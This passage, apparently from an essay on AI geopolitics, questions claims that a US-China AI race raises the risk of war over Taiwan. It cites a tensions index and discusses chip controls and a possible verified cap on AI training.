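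These probabilities are invented. No source establishes that racing raises the risk of war, let alone by how much. Racing could reduce the risk if better American AI strengthened Taiwan's defences and made Beijing less confident of winning, or if fear of losing access to chips made both governments more careful.

The history of tensions around Taiwan suggests that AI is not their main cause. Bloomberg's index of these tensions, based on Chinese military activity and official statements, peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The US introduced its main chip controls two months later. The index rose again after Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president in 2024, but Beijing distrusted his party's position on independence long before the AI race. The index could still miss a growing fear of American AI among Chinese leaders.

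If China was willing to accept restraint, a verified cap on AI training could reduce its fear of a decisive American lead, but it would not settle who should govern Taiwan. If Washington also eased its chip controls in return, China would have more to lose from a war that closed TSMC's factories.
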